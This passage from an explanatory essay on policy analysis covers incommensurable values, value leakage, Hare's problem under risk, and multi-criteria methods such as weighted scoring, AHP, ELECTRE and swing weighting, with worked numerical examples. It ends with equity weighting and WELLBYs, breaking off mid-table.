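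Chang thinks we can prevent the reversals by creating new reasons. When the reasons we are given don't settle a choice between options on a par, we can create one by committing to an option. If the hospital commits to P, it has a reason to refuse the first exchange. This fits careers and marriages well, because people who keep switching never get what makes either worthwhile. But a hospital that can create a reason by an act of will may also be able to cancel it that way the following year, and the reversals could then return.

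### Value leakage

A similar loss can occur without anyone changing their mind. Suppose two hospitals each choose between P and Q, and the second can buy P for $10 less than the first. The first hospital chooses P and the second chooses Q. Both choices meet Sen's standard, because a saving of $10 doesn't make P better than Q. But if the hospitals had swapped choices, they would have had the same two technologies between them and $10 left over. Herlitz calls this value leakage. If it happens a thousand times, the hospitals lose $10,000 that could have paid for other benefits.

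The losses can be much larger if very unequal options count as incommensurable. Suppose planners accept both the plain total of QALYs and the total that counts longer life twice. Q then remains incommensurable with P as long as it gives fewer than 8.8 extra years. If the second hospital can offer a version of Q that gives 8.7 extra years, the first might choose the ordinary Q while the second chooses P. If each hospital has 1,000 similar patients, the opposite choices would have given them 700 more years of life in total. The council made the same kind of mistake when it introduced the speed limit and refused to build the crossings.

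Herlitz notes that value leakage is partly a problem of coordination. An official who made both hospitals' decisions would see that one combination was worse than another and reject it. That works well for two hospitals under one authority, but a national health service makes thousands of decisions, often years apart, and nobody can compare every combination. Broome's reply doesn't help, because neither hospital has an earlier choice to repudiate. A commitment by one hospital doesn't help either, because it doesn't bind the other. To prevent leakage, the hospitals need to share a commitment or a rate of exchange.

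### Hare's problem

Risk raises another difficulty, which Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, introduced. In Francis and Gustafsson's version, a woman cares about pay and fulfilment. She can't rank a career as a lawyer against one as a poet, and an extra dollar of salary wouldn't change that. A fair coin will decide her career, but she can choose between two gambles:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
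| Without a bonus | Lawyer | Poet |
| With a bonus | Poet + $1 | Lawyer + $1 |

Both gambles give her an even chance of each career, but one also gives her a dollar whichever career she gets. According to the principle of stochastic dominance, she should prefer a gamble that gives her the same chances of better outcomes, so she should choose the one with the extra dollar.

But neither gamble has a better outcome than the other, whether the coin lands heads or tails. On heads, for example, she compares being a lawyer with being a poet who earns an extra dollar, and neither is better. Under another plausible principle, which Bales and colleagues call Competitiveness, she may choose a gamble if its outcome is no worse than the alternative's however the coin lands, so she may refuse the bonus. This principle applies Sen's standard to each way the world could turn out.

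One argument for Competitiveness is that once the chooser knows how the coin landed, she won't prefer the outcome she turned down. Francis and Gustafsson reply that we can't always adopt the attitudes we know we will have later. If you can bet on either heads or tails to win a prize, you know that one bet will turn out better than the other, but you should still be indifferent between them before the toss.

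They also compare the gambles by what she cares about. The two are equally good for fulfilment, because each gives her the same chance of being a poet. If lawyers earn g dollars more than poets, the gamble without a bonus pays g − 1 dollars more on heads, and the gamble with a bonus pays g + 1 dollars more on tails. The gamble with a bonus is therefore better for pay overall, and nothing she cares about favours the other gamble.

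Their main argument adds a third gamble, which makes her a poet on heads and a lawyer on tails, with no bonus. The gamble with the bonus is a dollar better than this however the coin lands. If she doesn't care which side of the coin brings which career, the third gamble is also exactly as good as the original one without the bonus, so she should take the bonus. A critic might say that she can't be indifferent in this way about careers she can't rank. Francis and Gustafsson derive her indifference from easier comparisons. Unemployment is worse than either career for both pay and fulfilment, so it shouldn't matter to her whether heads brings law and tails unemployment, or the reverse. Now suppose there are three equally likely events:

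| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lawyer | Poet | Unemployed |
| 2 | Unemployed | Poet | Lawyer |
| 3 | Poet | Unemployed | Lawyer |
| 4 | Poet | Lawyer | Unemployed |

Each gamble is the one above it with unemployment and one of the careers swapped. If she can ignore an event in which two gambles have the same outcome, she is indifferent between each gamble and the next, and so between gambles 1 and 4. These differ only in that law and poetry are swapped, so she is indifferent to that swap too.

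Hare's own solution, called prospectism, uses a set of utility functions to represent an incomplete ranking. The woman considers every function u that is consistent with the preferences she does have, and may choose a gamble if it has the highest expected utility on at least one of them. Since every such function gives more utility to a career with an extra dollar,

½u(poet + $1) + ½u(lawyer + $1) > ½u(lawyer) + ½u(poet)

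The bonus wins on all the functions, so she should take it. Bales and colleagues reject prospectism because it conflicts with Competitiveness.

The case for the bonus seems stronger, especially for a government. If 1,000 people face separate coin tosses, about half will become lawyers and half poets under either policy, and the bonus leaves them $1,000 better off between them. Commitment also supports the bonus, because whichever career the woman commits to, the bonus doesn't lower her chance of getting it. A government that wants to use Sen's standard for risky policies should therefore compare the policies' overall prospects, not only their outcomes in each possible state of the world.

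### A two-step theory

Sen's standard may also permit too much. In *Toward a Hybrid Theory of How to Allocate Health-related Resources* (2023), Herlitz compares two ways to spend a health budget. Allocation A produces 30,000 QALYs and scores 0.5 out of 1 for meeting the most serious needs. Allocation B produces 20,000 QALYs and scores 0.7. Both are maximal, but Herlitz denies that officials may simply pick one. He argues that they still need a reason to resolve the conflict between health and need, and that a decision affecting so many people needs more legitimacy than the fact that nothing else was better. He also warns that when the official criteria leave several options open, something else, possibly prejudice, will determine the choice.

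Such cases may be common. A ministry can divide its budget in countless ways. It can easily dismiss most of them, but Herlitz expects the difficult comparisons to cluster among the best options.

He therefore proposes that officials first discard every option that isn't maximal, then choose from the rest by appealing to a value to which society has committed itself. This adapts Chang's idea that people can create reasons. Since no single person may create reasons for everyone else, citizens must do it together through democratic institutions. A society committed to solidarity with the weak would presumably choose allocation B. An ordinary general election isn't enough, because voters have to know what they are committing themselves to. Herlitz thinks societies haven't yet made such commitments. In *Incommensurability and healthcare priority setting* (2024), he adds that accepting incommensurability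 lets a health service keep its criteria while giving the decision process a significant role.

This is why officials should use a public value instead of their own preferences, but that value has to be fairly precise. A ministry can't work out from "solidarity with the weak" how many QALYs to give up for a higher score on need. If hospitals interpret the phrase differently, value is lost as before.

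The theory can also lead officials round in a circle. Suppose a society has committed itself to local services, and its ministry compares these policies, which are invented:

| Policy | QALYs | Need score | Rank for local services |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30,000 | 0.6 | Third |
| Y | 20,000 | 0.7 | Second |
| Z | 29,000 | 0.5 | First |

X dominates Z, but Y is incommensurable with both. If the ministry has X and the only alternative is Y, it switches to Y, which does more for local services. If Z then becomes the only alternative, it switches to Z for the same reason. If X becomes available again, the ministry pays to return to it, because X is better than Z for both health and need. With all three available at once, the ministry would discard Z and choose Y, so it goes in a circle only when it makes its decisions one at a time. To prevent this, the society would need a commitment under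 which a worse option never ranks above a better one, such as a fixed weight for need against QALYs.

### Keeping the single number

If the ministry fixes a weight, it again ranks every policy by a single number. Herlitz considers this the other way to respond to incommensurability. Officials accept that the number misdescribes the values, but they make sure the ranking is consistent with every comparison that does hold. For instance, the worse version of Q must never rank above the ordinary one.

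Using a single number to rank the options prevents value leakage. If P at full price ranks at least as high as Q, then P at a lower price must rank above Q, so a second hospital that uses the same number can't choose Q. A single number also prevents the circle of exchanges, and lets governments keep using cost-benefit analysis and the standard theory of choice under risk.

Ranking incommensurable options by a single number leads officials to treat some as better when they aren't. If P and Q are incommensurable, there is no more reason to choose one than the other, but a planner who adds up QALYs will choose Q every time. Other sets of numbers would fit the genuine comparisons equally well. If A is better than B, and C is incommensurable with both, one acceptable set ranks C first and another ranks it last. Both sets rank A above B, so that comparison can't help officials choose between them.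 More research can't correct the ranking either, because the options have no exact ranking.

Herlitz also worries that always using the same unjustified number could disadvantage the same people every time. If Q always beats P, patients who would benefit most from a longer life may always lose out. A health service could avoid this by using different acceptable numbers in different years, but two decisions made in different years could then together be worse than an available alternative.

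Herlitz finds neither response very appealing. They look better in combination. If citizens openly adopt a weight as their collective commitment, officials can apply it consistently, and the weight is no longer just an analyst's arbitrary choice. The resulting number would show that Q fits the weight citizens have chosen, not that Q is better than P, and citizens could choose a different weight.

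### Looking for a better option

Sometimes the chooser can avoid the problem by describing the options in more detail. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, give the example of an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange. The two expect to have to fight over it or split it, until they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so each can have everything they want.

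Even when only one value matters, an official can benefit from describing her options in more detail. Suppose she values a flood barrier at 10 because she hasn't yet distinguished between two possible designs, one worth 8 and the other worth 12. Once she does, she can choose the one worth 12. London and Mohseni prove that refining the best option in this way has a positive expected value if it takes no time, money or effort, the official's current valuation equals what she expects it to be after refinement, and she thinks the refined versions might differ in value.

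The same can happen with incommensurable options. Suppose doctors find that Q's benefits of (4, 8) are an average over two ways of giving the treatment, one with benefits of (4.5, 10.5) and the other (3.5, 5.5). The first is better than P for both quality and length of life, so the planner can choose it without deciding how to weigh one against the other. London and Mohseni prove that there is some chance of such a discovery if the planner's beliefs allow for it. This assumption is close to the conclusion, and the theorem doesn't show that the chance is large.

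Searching also takes time, during which patients go untreated. London and Mohseni's rule is to continue as long as the expected gain from the next refinement is greater than what is lost by searching for it, assuming these gains keep shrinking. It is well worth checking for a better version of each option before weighing one value against another. But even when a ministry has found all the improvements it can, the remaining options may still be incommensurable.

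### When every option wrongs someone

In *The Costs of Tragedy*, Nussbaum (2000) distinguishes two questions about a choice. The "obvious question" is what to do. The "tragic question" is whether any of the options is free from serious moral wrongdoing. Someone can answer the obvious question correctly even when every option involves serious moral wrongdoing.

Suppose a river is about to flood a town, and the authority can save the town only by diverting the water onto a village it has promised to protect. Even if saving the town is clearly better, the authority still breaks its promise to the villagers. A cost-benefit analysis can include the value of their homes without recording that the authority owed them protection.

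Tragic choices don't have to involve incommensurable options. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a Nazi guard forces a mother to choose which of her two children will live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that her options may be equally bad, and that the dilemma may come from equally strong obligations to each child. Two options may also be incommensurable even though choosing either wrongs nobody. So neither an account of how to choose between incommensurable options nor a complete ranking of options answers the tragic question.

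Pomona College's *Cost Benefit Analysis Notes for October 6*, from a course that discussed Nussbaum's article, object that cost-benefit analysis doesn't logically require neglecting the tragic question. An official can calculate which option is best and then ask whether it wrongs anyone. Nussbaum can agree, since she accepts cost-benefit analysis as a way to decide what to do. She asks the tragic question as well because it helps people think about how to design a society in which such choices arise less often. The authority owes the villagers compensation, and it also has reason to build a reservoir before the next flood so that it won't have to choose between the village and the town again.

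## How do multi-criteria methods work, and what do they leave to judgement?

A government with no common unit for its goals can still compare its options one goal at a time. Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher and economist, defended this idea in the debates over socialist planning after the First World War. In 1919 he described two factories that make the same amount of the same product. One uses 200 workers and 100 tons of coal, and the other uses 300 workers and 40 tons.

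In a market, prices determine which factory is cheaper. If a ton of coal costs p times as much as a worker, the first factory costs 200 + 100p and the second costs 300 + 40p, so the first is cheaper whenever p is below about 1.67. A planner without prices must consider how much coal people will need in future, and whether engineers will learn to use water power or solar heat better. Neurath wrote that if thousands might freeze because an earlier generation burned too much coal, it could make sense to use more labour now. He saw no way to reduce the two plans to a common unit.

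The economist Ludwig von Mises thought that economic calculation was impossible without market prices. Martinez-Alier, Munda and O'Neill (1998) point out in *Weak comparability of values as a foundation for ecological economics* that Oskar Lange and Fred Taylor, who proposed that socialist planners set prices by trial and error, shared Mises's assumption that rational choice needs a common unit. Neurath rejected that assumption, and his example gives him some support, because we can understand the choice between coal and labour without a price. But Mises's argument gets stronger as the number of goods grows, since nobody can inspect every way of making millions of products from one another. A council choosing a reservoir site from three options is much more like Neurath's planner.

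Neurath also denied that pleasure comes in units that we can add up, even for one person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Economy*, he wanted to describe how people would live under each plan, including what they would eat, how they would be housed, how much they would read and how often they would fall ill. People would then judge directly which way of life was more desirable as a whole. He would rather toss a coin than rely on an inadequate theory. He first argued for an economy without money, but his method doesn't require one. He later made only the weaker claim that calculating in money is not the only basis for rational decisions.

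### Weak comparability

Martinez-Alier and colleagues build on Neurath. Under what they call strong comparability, people can rank all the options by a single comparative term, such as "more valuable". Under weak comparability, values conflict and no such term can resolve the conflict, but people can still choose rationally by practical judgement. Like Chang, they use "incommensurable" for values with no common unit, and they don't infer from the lack of a common unit that the options are incomparable.

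Part of their argument comes from the philosopher Peter Geach. If someone is a good economist, and all economists are people, it doesn't follow that she is a good person. "Good" therefore seems to need a noun, and when someone claims that X is better than Y, we should ask "a better what?" The same valley can be a good habitat and a bad place to farm. This is a fair point about language, but it doesn't rule out an overall ranking. A council can ask which project is the better use of £10 million, and "use of £10 million" supplies the noun.

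The practical examples from Munda (2013) in *On the Foundations of Well-Being Economics and Policy* are more convincing. The ecological footprint of a city is the area of land and water needed to support its people and absorb their waste. A government that cared only about reducing Rome's footprint would replace the Colosseum with trees. Monetary accounts can also be misleading. If a country uses up half of a forest and the price of the remaining timber doubles, the forest's total value stays the same, so the accounts don't show the loss. These examples are good reasons to keep separate records of different things, but they don't show how a government should choose once it has those records.

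### Weighted scoring

Suppose an authority is choosing between three schemes and scores each from 0 to 100 for health and for the environment. A score of 100 means 1,000 QALYs for health and 500 hectares of restored wetland for the environment, and 0 means no gain.

| Scheme | Health | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 90 |
| C | 50 | 50 |

No scheme dominates another. C, for example, is better than A for the environment and better than B for health.

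The commonest way to choose is weighted scoring. *Multi-criteria analysis*, a British government manual from 2009, traces it to the procedures that Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa published in 1976 to help people apply the theory of expected utility to decisions with several criteria. In the simplest version, the authority gives each criterion a weight, multiplies each score by the weight of its criterion, and adds up the results. If option i scores sᵢⱼ on criterion j, which has weight wⱼ, its total is

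Sᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼsᵢⱼ

With weights of 0.5 each, A gets 55, B gets 60 and C gets 50, so the authority chooses B.

C can't win with any weights. If the weight of health is w and the weight of the environment is 1 − w, the totals are

A = 20 + 70w

B = 90 − 60w

C = 50

A and B tie at about 57.7 points when w is 7/13, or about 0.54. A scores more than that when w is higher, and B does when w is lower, so one of them always beats C by at least 7.7 points. C could win at some value of w only if its environment score were above about 67.

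Someone might still prefer C because it does reasonably well on both criteria. Whether that is sensible depends partly on whether the authority can divide up the schemes. If it can, a third of A and two thirds of B would score 50 for health and about 67 for the environment, which is better than C. If the authority has to choose one whole scheme, a weighted sum can't express a preference for balance.

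Other formulas can select C. The full version of Keeney and Raiffa's approach lets criteria interact, so that the value of a point on one depends on the score for the other. One such formula raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. C then ranks first if the weight of health is between about 0.54 and 0.61. Ranking the schemes by their lowest score also selects C, whose lowest score is 50, compared with 30 for B and 20 for A. But these formulas need a meaningful zero. If a health score of zero stood for B's 300 QALYs, B's product would be 0 however much wetland it restored.

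All these formulas give the authority a single quantity to maximise. Some critics say weighted scoring is really no different from cost-benefit analysis, and Martinez-Alier and colleagues agree. In both methods, a big enough gain on one criterion makes up for any loss on another, and the scoring weights work like prices. Using scores instead of money therefore doesn't solve the problem for someone who thinks health and the environment have no rate of exchange.

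*MCDA for Complex Public Decisions* argues that weighted scoring makes decision-makers state their criteria and trade-offs openly, whereas a single net present value can hide them. Weighted scoring can also include effects that nobody has priced. But the manual warns that it cannot show that a scheme does more good than harm. B has the highest total, but it may still not be worth its cost. The authority should at least include doing nothing among the options and cost among the criteria.

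### Why a weight needs a range

Suppose an analyst stretches the health scale so that the worst of the three schemes scores 0 and the best scores 100. B now scores 0 for health, C 33 and A 100. The environment scores stay the same. With weights of 0.5 each, the totals are 60 for A, 45 for B and 42 for C. A now ranks first instead of B, although nothing about the schemes has changed.

This happens because equal weights now imply a different rate of exchange between health and the environment. On the original scales, 1,000 QALYs counted the same as 500 hectares, or 2 QALYs to the hectare. The new health scale covers only 600 QALYs, so 600 QALYs now count the same as 500 hectares, or 1.2 to the hectare. To keep the original rate, the analyst has to lower the weight of health to 0.375 and raise the weight of the environment to 0.625. B then wins again, by 56 to 50.

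A weight therefore means nothing until we know what the ends of the scale stand for. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* (2008) warns that if users of weighted averages keep the weights constant, the ranking depends on the scales they choose. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) adds that scales running from the worst available option to the best tend to exaggerate small differences.

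The standard remedy is swing weighting, which the UK Government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* calls the critical element of the method. The analyst asks people whether they would prefer an improvement from the bottom to the top of the health scale or the same improvement on the environment scale, rather than asking how important health is. The preferred improvement gets a weight of 100, and the other gets 50 if it seems half as valuable.

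The manual illustrates this with a family buying a toaster. Fred, the father, cares most about even toasting and wants to give it the highest weight. His daughter points out that every toaster on their shortlist toasts fairly evenly, so the difference between them hardly matters. The family gives evenness 15 points out of 100 and the £12 price difference 30 points. Similarly, a government might rightly give safety a low weight when all its options are about equally safe, even though it cares about safety more than anything else.

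Adding up the scores also requires that people can judge an option on one criterion without knowing how it does on the others. In the manual's example, most diners choose a main dish without looking at the wine list but choose the wine to suit the dish, so a score for wine alone would make little sense. Similarly, if people value a wetland more when they are well enough to visit it, the authority can't simply add points for health to points for the environment.

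Double counting is a related mistake. Suppose the authority adds "hospital admissions avoided" as a third criterion, each scheme gets the same score for it as for health, and all three criteria have equal weight. A then gets 67 while B and C get 50, so A wins only because health is counted twice. The manual suggests checking whether people keep looking back at their scores for one criterion to score another. If they do, the two may be the same thing under different names, and the analyst should combine them.

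### The analytic hierarchy process

Many people find it easier to compare two things than to give each a number. Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process (AHP) takes advantage of this. Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, explain how it works. For every pair of criteria, people say how many times more important one is than the other. If cᵢⱼ is the answer for i over j, the answer for j over i is 1/cᵢⱼ. The answers are consistent if

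cᵢⱼ × cⱼₖ = cᵢₖ

for any three criteria. If health is twice as important as the environment, and the environment is three times as important as noise, health should be six times as important as noise.

People are rarely this consistent, so the analyst needs weights that fit their answers as well as possible. Saaty arranges the answers in a table, or matrix, C, and finds the weights w that satisfy

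Cw = λw

where λ is the largest number for which this is possible. If the answers are consistent, the weights simply reproduce them. If they aren't, the weights are a compromise, and a consistency ratio measures how bad the conflict is. Above 0.10, the usual advice is to ask people to reconsider. The analyst then uses the same procedure to compare the options on each criterion, and combines the results in a weighted sum.

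In the original version of AHP, the options' results on each criterion are shares that add up to 1. Suppose people's comparisons of the three schemes match the scores in the table. The health scores add up to 170, so A's share is 90/170, or 0.53. With equal weights for health and the environment, B comes first. Suppose someone then proposes scheme D, which is worse than B on both criteria.

| Scheme | Health | Environment | Result without D | Result with D |
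|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 0.327 | 0.292 |
| B | 30 | 90 | 0.369 | 0.271 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 0.303 | 0.243 |
| D | 10 | 80 | – | 0.194 |

Adding D makes A the winner, even though B dominates D and nobody would choose D. This is called rank reversal, and Valerie Belton and Tony Gear first showed in 1983 that it can happen in AHP. Because D does well for the environment, it raises the environment total from 160 to 240, so each environment point becomes a smaller share of the total. The health total rises only from 170 to 180. Without D, a health point counts for 0.94 environment points, and with D it counts for 1.33. The criteria weights are still 0.5, but the scales have changed, as happened when the analyst stretched the health scale.

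Saaty and Luis Vargas replied that a new option can legitimately change the decision. They have a point if D reveals a fact, such as that wetland is much easier to restore than anyone thought. But D might reveal no such fact, and if it does, the authority should reconsider its weights openly. Saaty and Vargas also proposed dividing each score by the best score on its criterion instead of by the total. B then stays ahead of A when D arrives. But A would still move into first place if a new option did one and a half times as well as B for the environment and almost nothing for health. *A modified axiomatic foundation of the analytic hierarchy process* (2020) proves that the ranking is stable when the options rank in the same order on every criterion, but the authority has little need for a method in that case.

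Mazurek and Calvo found another kind of reversal in a real decision. NASA asked astronauts to compare 20 features of a planned space station near the Moon, two at a time. The astronauts said only which feature was more important, not by how much, or that the two were equal. NASA converted "more important" to 2, "equal" to 1 and "less important" to ½. For the first six features, this ranks trash removal just above a room table, by 0.163 to 0.162. If "more important" is converted to 6 instead, the table ranks higher, by 0.147 to 0.137.

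The example is a little less damaging than it looks. When "more important" stands for 2, the consistency ratio is 0.08, which is acceptable. When it stands for 6, the ratio is about 0.6, so an analyst who followed the usual advice would have asked the astronauts to reconsider their comparisons. The problem is also easy to avoid, because Mazurek and Calvo prove that it can't happen if the analyst calculates each weight by multiplying the n numbers in a row of the matrix and taking the nth root. That method gives the table and trash removal equal weight whatever number "more important" stands for.

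### Outranking

A group of methods developed in France, of which ELECTRE is the best known, doesn't add up scores at all. They compare options in pairs. One option outranks another if it passes two tests:

1. **Concordance.** The criteria on which it is at least as good have a large enough total weight.
2. **Discordance.** It is not much worse on any single criterion. If it is, that criterion has a veto.

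The weights here work more like votes than prices, because a criterion counts in full however small the difference between the options. For example, health might have a weight of 0.6 and the environment 0.4. An option might then need criteria with a combined weight of at least 0.6 in its favour, with a veto if it falls more than 45 points behind on any criterion.

| Comparison | Weight in favour | Points behind on the environment | Outranks? |
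|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 0.6 | 30 | Yes |
| C over B | 0.6 | 40 | Yes |
| A over B | 0.6 | 70 | No, because of the veto |

The opposite comparisons all fail, because only the environment supports them. So A outranks C and C outranks B, but A and B are incomparable. The authority has no complete ordering and nothing to maximise. But it learns that no scheme outranks A, and that choosing A over B would mean accepting a very large environmental loss.

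The ranking can also be circular. The ministry that preferred whichever policy did better on most of its three goals, health, liberty and fairness, was in effect using an outranking method with equal weights and no veto. If falling two points behind on any goal triggered a veto, none of its three policies would outrank another, which would end the circle but leave the ministry without a ranking.

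Martinez-Alier and colleagues prefer such methods for environmental policy because people may be unable to make substitutes for some natural resources. Income from a factory, for example, cannot make up for losing the only source of drinking water. They also want minimum levels for such resources. Suppose the authority rejects any scheme that scores below 40 on any criterion. A fails on the environment and B fails on health, so the authority chooses C, which no weighted sum would select.

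This floor differs from the veto in the table, which depends on the gap between two options. Any floor above 30 and up to 50 leaves only C. A floor of 25 would leave both B and C, and a floor of 60 would leave no options.

Floors can also rule out a scheme that does much better on one goal because it falls slightly short on another. Suppose a fourth scheme scored 100 for health and 39 for the environment. The authority would reject it and choose C, giving up 500 QALYs because the fourth scheme falls five hectares short of the floor. This could be right if a wetland below a certain size dries out, or if the law guarantees everyone a minimum standard of care. Without a reason like that, it is hard to see why the last five hectares should matter so much more than the five before them.

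The manual criticises outranking mainly for its rather arbitrary thresholds, but it also lists some advantages. An option that does terribly on one criterion often provokes strong opposition, and outranking takes this into account. When information is missing, an analyst can also leave two options incomparable for the time being instead of treating them as equally good.

### How common is rank reversal?

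Some form of rank reversal affects virtually every multi-criteria method, according to *Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (2023), and experts still disagree about what it means. In *Closing a 17-Year Gap*, Cabral, Giarda and colleagues (2025) measured how often rank reversal happens. They reproduced 27 worked examples from publications on 20 methods, not including AHP or ELECTRE, and ran three tests on each example.

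First, they made the losing options slightly worse. The winner stayed the same in 26 of the 27 examples. Second, they applied each method to two options at a time and checked whether the results were circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. This happened in four examples. Third, they used these paired results to build a new ranking, which differed from the original in 13 examples, or 48%.

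These results are striking because researchers had picked most of the examples to show their methods at their best. As with scheme D, the main cause was that many methods adjust each score using all the options in the list, so removing some options changes the scores of the rest. The first test is fairly reassuring for a government that wants only the best project. A government that funds projects from the top of a list until the money runs out has more reason to worry, since the order further down may depend on which other projects applied.

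Cabral and colleagues describe two views of such reversals. Xiaoting Wang and Evangelos Triantaphyllou, who proposed the three tests, regard the reversals as faults that a reliable method shouldn't have. José Figueira and Bernard Roy reply that there is no true ranking to discover. In their view, unstable results reflect how little the data determine.

If two options are incommensurable, neither order is correct, so Figueira and Roy are right that a reversal isn't an error about which is better. But the reason for the change still matters. If a council prefers B to A until it hears about D, it can't give the people who would have benefited from B a reason for changing its mind. A simple weighted sum avoids this as long as the ends of each scale stay fixed, because the totals for A and B then don't depend on D.

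### Criteria as voters

In 1986 Kenneth Arrow and Hervé Raynaud pointed out that choosing between options on several criteria is a lot like holding an election. Munda explains that if each criterion only puts the options in order, we can treat the criteria as voters, and everything that economists have proved about voting applies. This includes Arrow's own theorem. With three or more options, no method based only on the criteria's rankings can meet all of these conditions, whatever the rankings are:

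- It always gives a complete ordering.
- If every criterion ranks one option above another, so does the method.
- How the method ranks two options depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
- No single criterion always determines the result.

The three schemes rank A, C, B on health and B, C, A on the environment. If a scheme gets two points for coming first, one for second and none for third, all three tie with two points. If we add D, which comes last on health and second on the environment, and give three points for first place, two for second and one for third, B gets four points, A and C get three each, and D gets two. Adding D makes B the winner, even though D ranks below B on both criteria.

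Each method has a different drawback. Outranking does not guarantee a complete ranking of the options. An authority that always decided by health, and used the environment only to break ties, would let one criterion determine the result. This is less objectionable than letting one voter determine an election, because a criterion, unlike a voter, can't be treated unfairly.

The theorem doesn't apply to weighted scoring, because weighted scoring uses more information. The authority knows that A yields 900 QALYs and C yields 500, not just that A yields more. But it also needs a rate of exchange between QALYs and hectares, just as cardinal scales for Ann and Ben are not enough without a way to compare them. People provide this rate when they answer the swing-weighting question. If they can't answer it, or give a wide range of answers, weighted scoring can't help them choose between A and B.

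### What remains for judgement

Arithmetic and evidence settle a good deal. An analyst can eliminate dominated options, adjust the weights when a scale changes, and look for double counting without making any value judgement. How many QALYs a scheme produces is a factual question. Several choices remain:

1. which options to consider
2. which criteria to use, and how to measure them
3. how much each further point on a criterion is worth
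4. how much of one good makes up for a loss of another
5. whether some losses are unacceptable whatever the gains, and where to draw the line
6. what to do if the method leaves several options unranked

The first two are easy to overlook because analysts make them before any calculation. The manual describes a workshop at the computer company ICL, where managers wanted to cancel a project and its developers wanted to continue it. The analysis confirmed that the two sides were far apart. After sleeping on it, the participants came up with further options and agreed on a joint venture and partial sale that cut the company's costs and increased its benefits. Changing the weights on the original two options could not have produced this solution.

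The choice of measure can matter just as much. Suppose the authority measured the environment by the number of species protected instead of hectares, and C's wetland was the only breeding site of several rare birds. If C scored 95 on the environment and the other scores stayed the same, C would dominate B and beat A with equal weights. Both measures are reasonable, but each covers only part of what "the environment" means.

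Munda's social multi-criteria evaluation makes these early choices part of the analysis. The analysts identify the groups a policy would affect, the objectives that matter to them, and a criterion and score for each objective. Munda gives the example of a government that wants economic growth, takes research as a criterion, and scores it by patents per million inhabitants. Another analyst could reasonably have chosen differently at each step. The analysts enter the scores in a table of options and criteria, called an impact matrix, and explain how the outcome depends on their assumptions. The mathematics ensures that the conclusions follow from those assumptions.

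Munda gives two reasons why a common unit may be unavailable. Technical incommensurability arises because experts can describe the same system in different ways, such as by hectares or by species. Social incommensurability arises because groups have different legitimate values. He mentions a World Bank document that suggested sending toxic waste to Africa because compensation would be cheap there. He argues that putting a low price on harm to poor people is a political decision, even if an economist presents it as a technical one. This is a good reason to record who bears the losses, though a cost-benefit analysis could include this too.

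Martinez-Alier and colleagues do not believe in "algorithmic solutions" to multi-criteria problems, and think that the quality of a decision depends partly on how people reach it. Multi-criteria methods do leave many choices to judgement, but they can still add to ordinary discussion by showing people which of their disagreements affect the result. In the weighted sum for the three schemes, for example, people who give health a weight of 0.2 and people who give it 0.5 should both choose B, so they can stop arguing about the weight.

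People on opposite sides of 0.54 still disagree. The manual suggests that they may find a second-best option that costs each side little. Suppose one group gives health a weight of 0.4 and another gives it 0.7:

| Scheme | Total with health at 0.4 | Total with health at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 69 |
| B | 66 | 48 |
| C | 50 | 50 |

C is both groups' second choice, but each would give up a lot by accepting it, 16 points for the first group and 19 for the second. Averaging the groups' weights doesn't produce a compromise either. It puts the weight on health at 0.55, and A, the first group's last choice, then wins by 58.5 to 57.

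## How should policy be analysed when citizens disagree about values?

The group that gave health a weight of 0.4 and the group that gave it 0.7 could each rank all three schemes, so neither group found any of them incommensurable. The authority's problem was having to choose one scheme for both groups.

An example from Boot, in *Problems of Incommensurability*, helps to separate disagreement about values from incommensurability. A health service has enough money to treat 500 of 1,000 patients with the same disease. Half of the patients have a serious form and would gain one QALY each, while the other half have a milder form and would gain two each. If one citizen thinks the greatest need comes first and another wants the greatest benefit, they disagree, but each knows whom to treat. Boot argues that even a single impartial judge might be unable to decide, because need and benefit may have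 no determinate weights.

If officials find two options incommensurable, Sen's standard lets them choose either. When citizens disagree, some will think the chosen option is definitely worse, and they can reasonably ask why their view lost. Officials cannot answer that question by showing them a calculation that uses somebody else's weights.

### Fair shares of what?

Paul Dolan proposes measuring all the effects of a policy in WELLBYs and giving extra weight to gains for the worst off. Thoma (2021), in *Weighing the Costs and Benefits of Public Policy*, objects that such weights can only reflect how WELLBYs are distributed. Suppose two policies would each leave Ann and Ben with a life satisfaction of 6. Under one, they have similar incomes and either could go to college. Under the other, Ann has twice Ben's income and only she could go, but Ben has never wanted to and doesn't mind. Dolan's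 method gives the two policies the same score, however much extra weight the worst off receive.

Many egalitarians would still object to the second policy, because they care about the distribution of resources or opportunities. Others care mainly about whether people can deal with each other as equals, which isn't a matter of distribution. Dolan could reply that these inequalities usually make people less satisfied, so WELLBYs will capture most of them. That may be true, but WELLBYs count inequalities only as causes of dissatisfaction, and Ben isn't dissatisfied.

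### Who bears the risk?

When a policy involves risk, equity weights can also give different answers depending on when an analyst applies them. Thoma adapts an example by the economist Peter Diamond. Amal and Bella are flatmates who are equally well off. One of them has to move out, and moving would be equally bad for either. You can choose Amal, choose Bella or toss a coin. Tossing a coin seems fairest, although one of them ends up moving whatever you do.

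Suppose each flatmate has a well-being of 10, moving would lower it to 8, and you add the square roots of their well-being to give priority to the worse off. Before the coin toss, each can expect a well-being of 9, so the total is √9 + √9 = 6. If you choose Amal instead, the total is √8 + √10 = 5.99, so the coin is better. But if you take the square roots after somebody has moved, the total is 5.99 in every case and the coin has no advantage.

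Thoma then describes two policies for a population of ten million. One spreads a small risk over everyone, and the other imposes a larger risk on 1,000 otherwise typical people.

| | Spread risk | Concentrated risk |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | 10,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Each one's chance of losing 30 WELLBYs | 0.002% | 10% |
| Each one's expected loss | 0.0006 | 3 |
| Expected number of victims | 200 | 100 |
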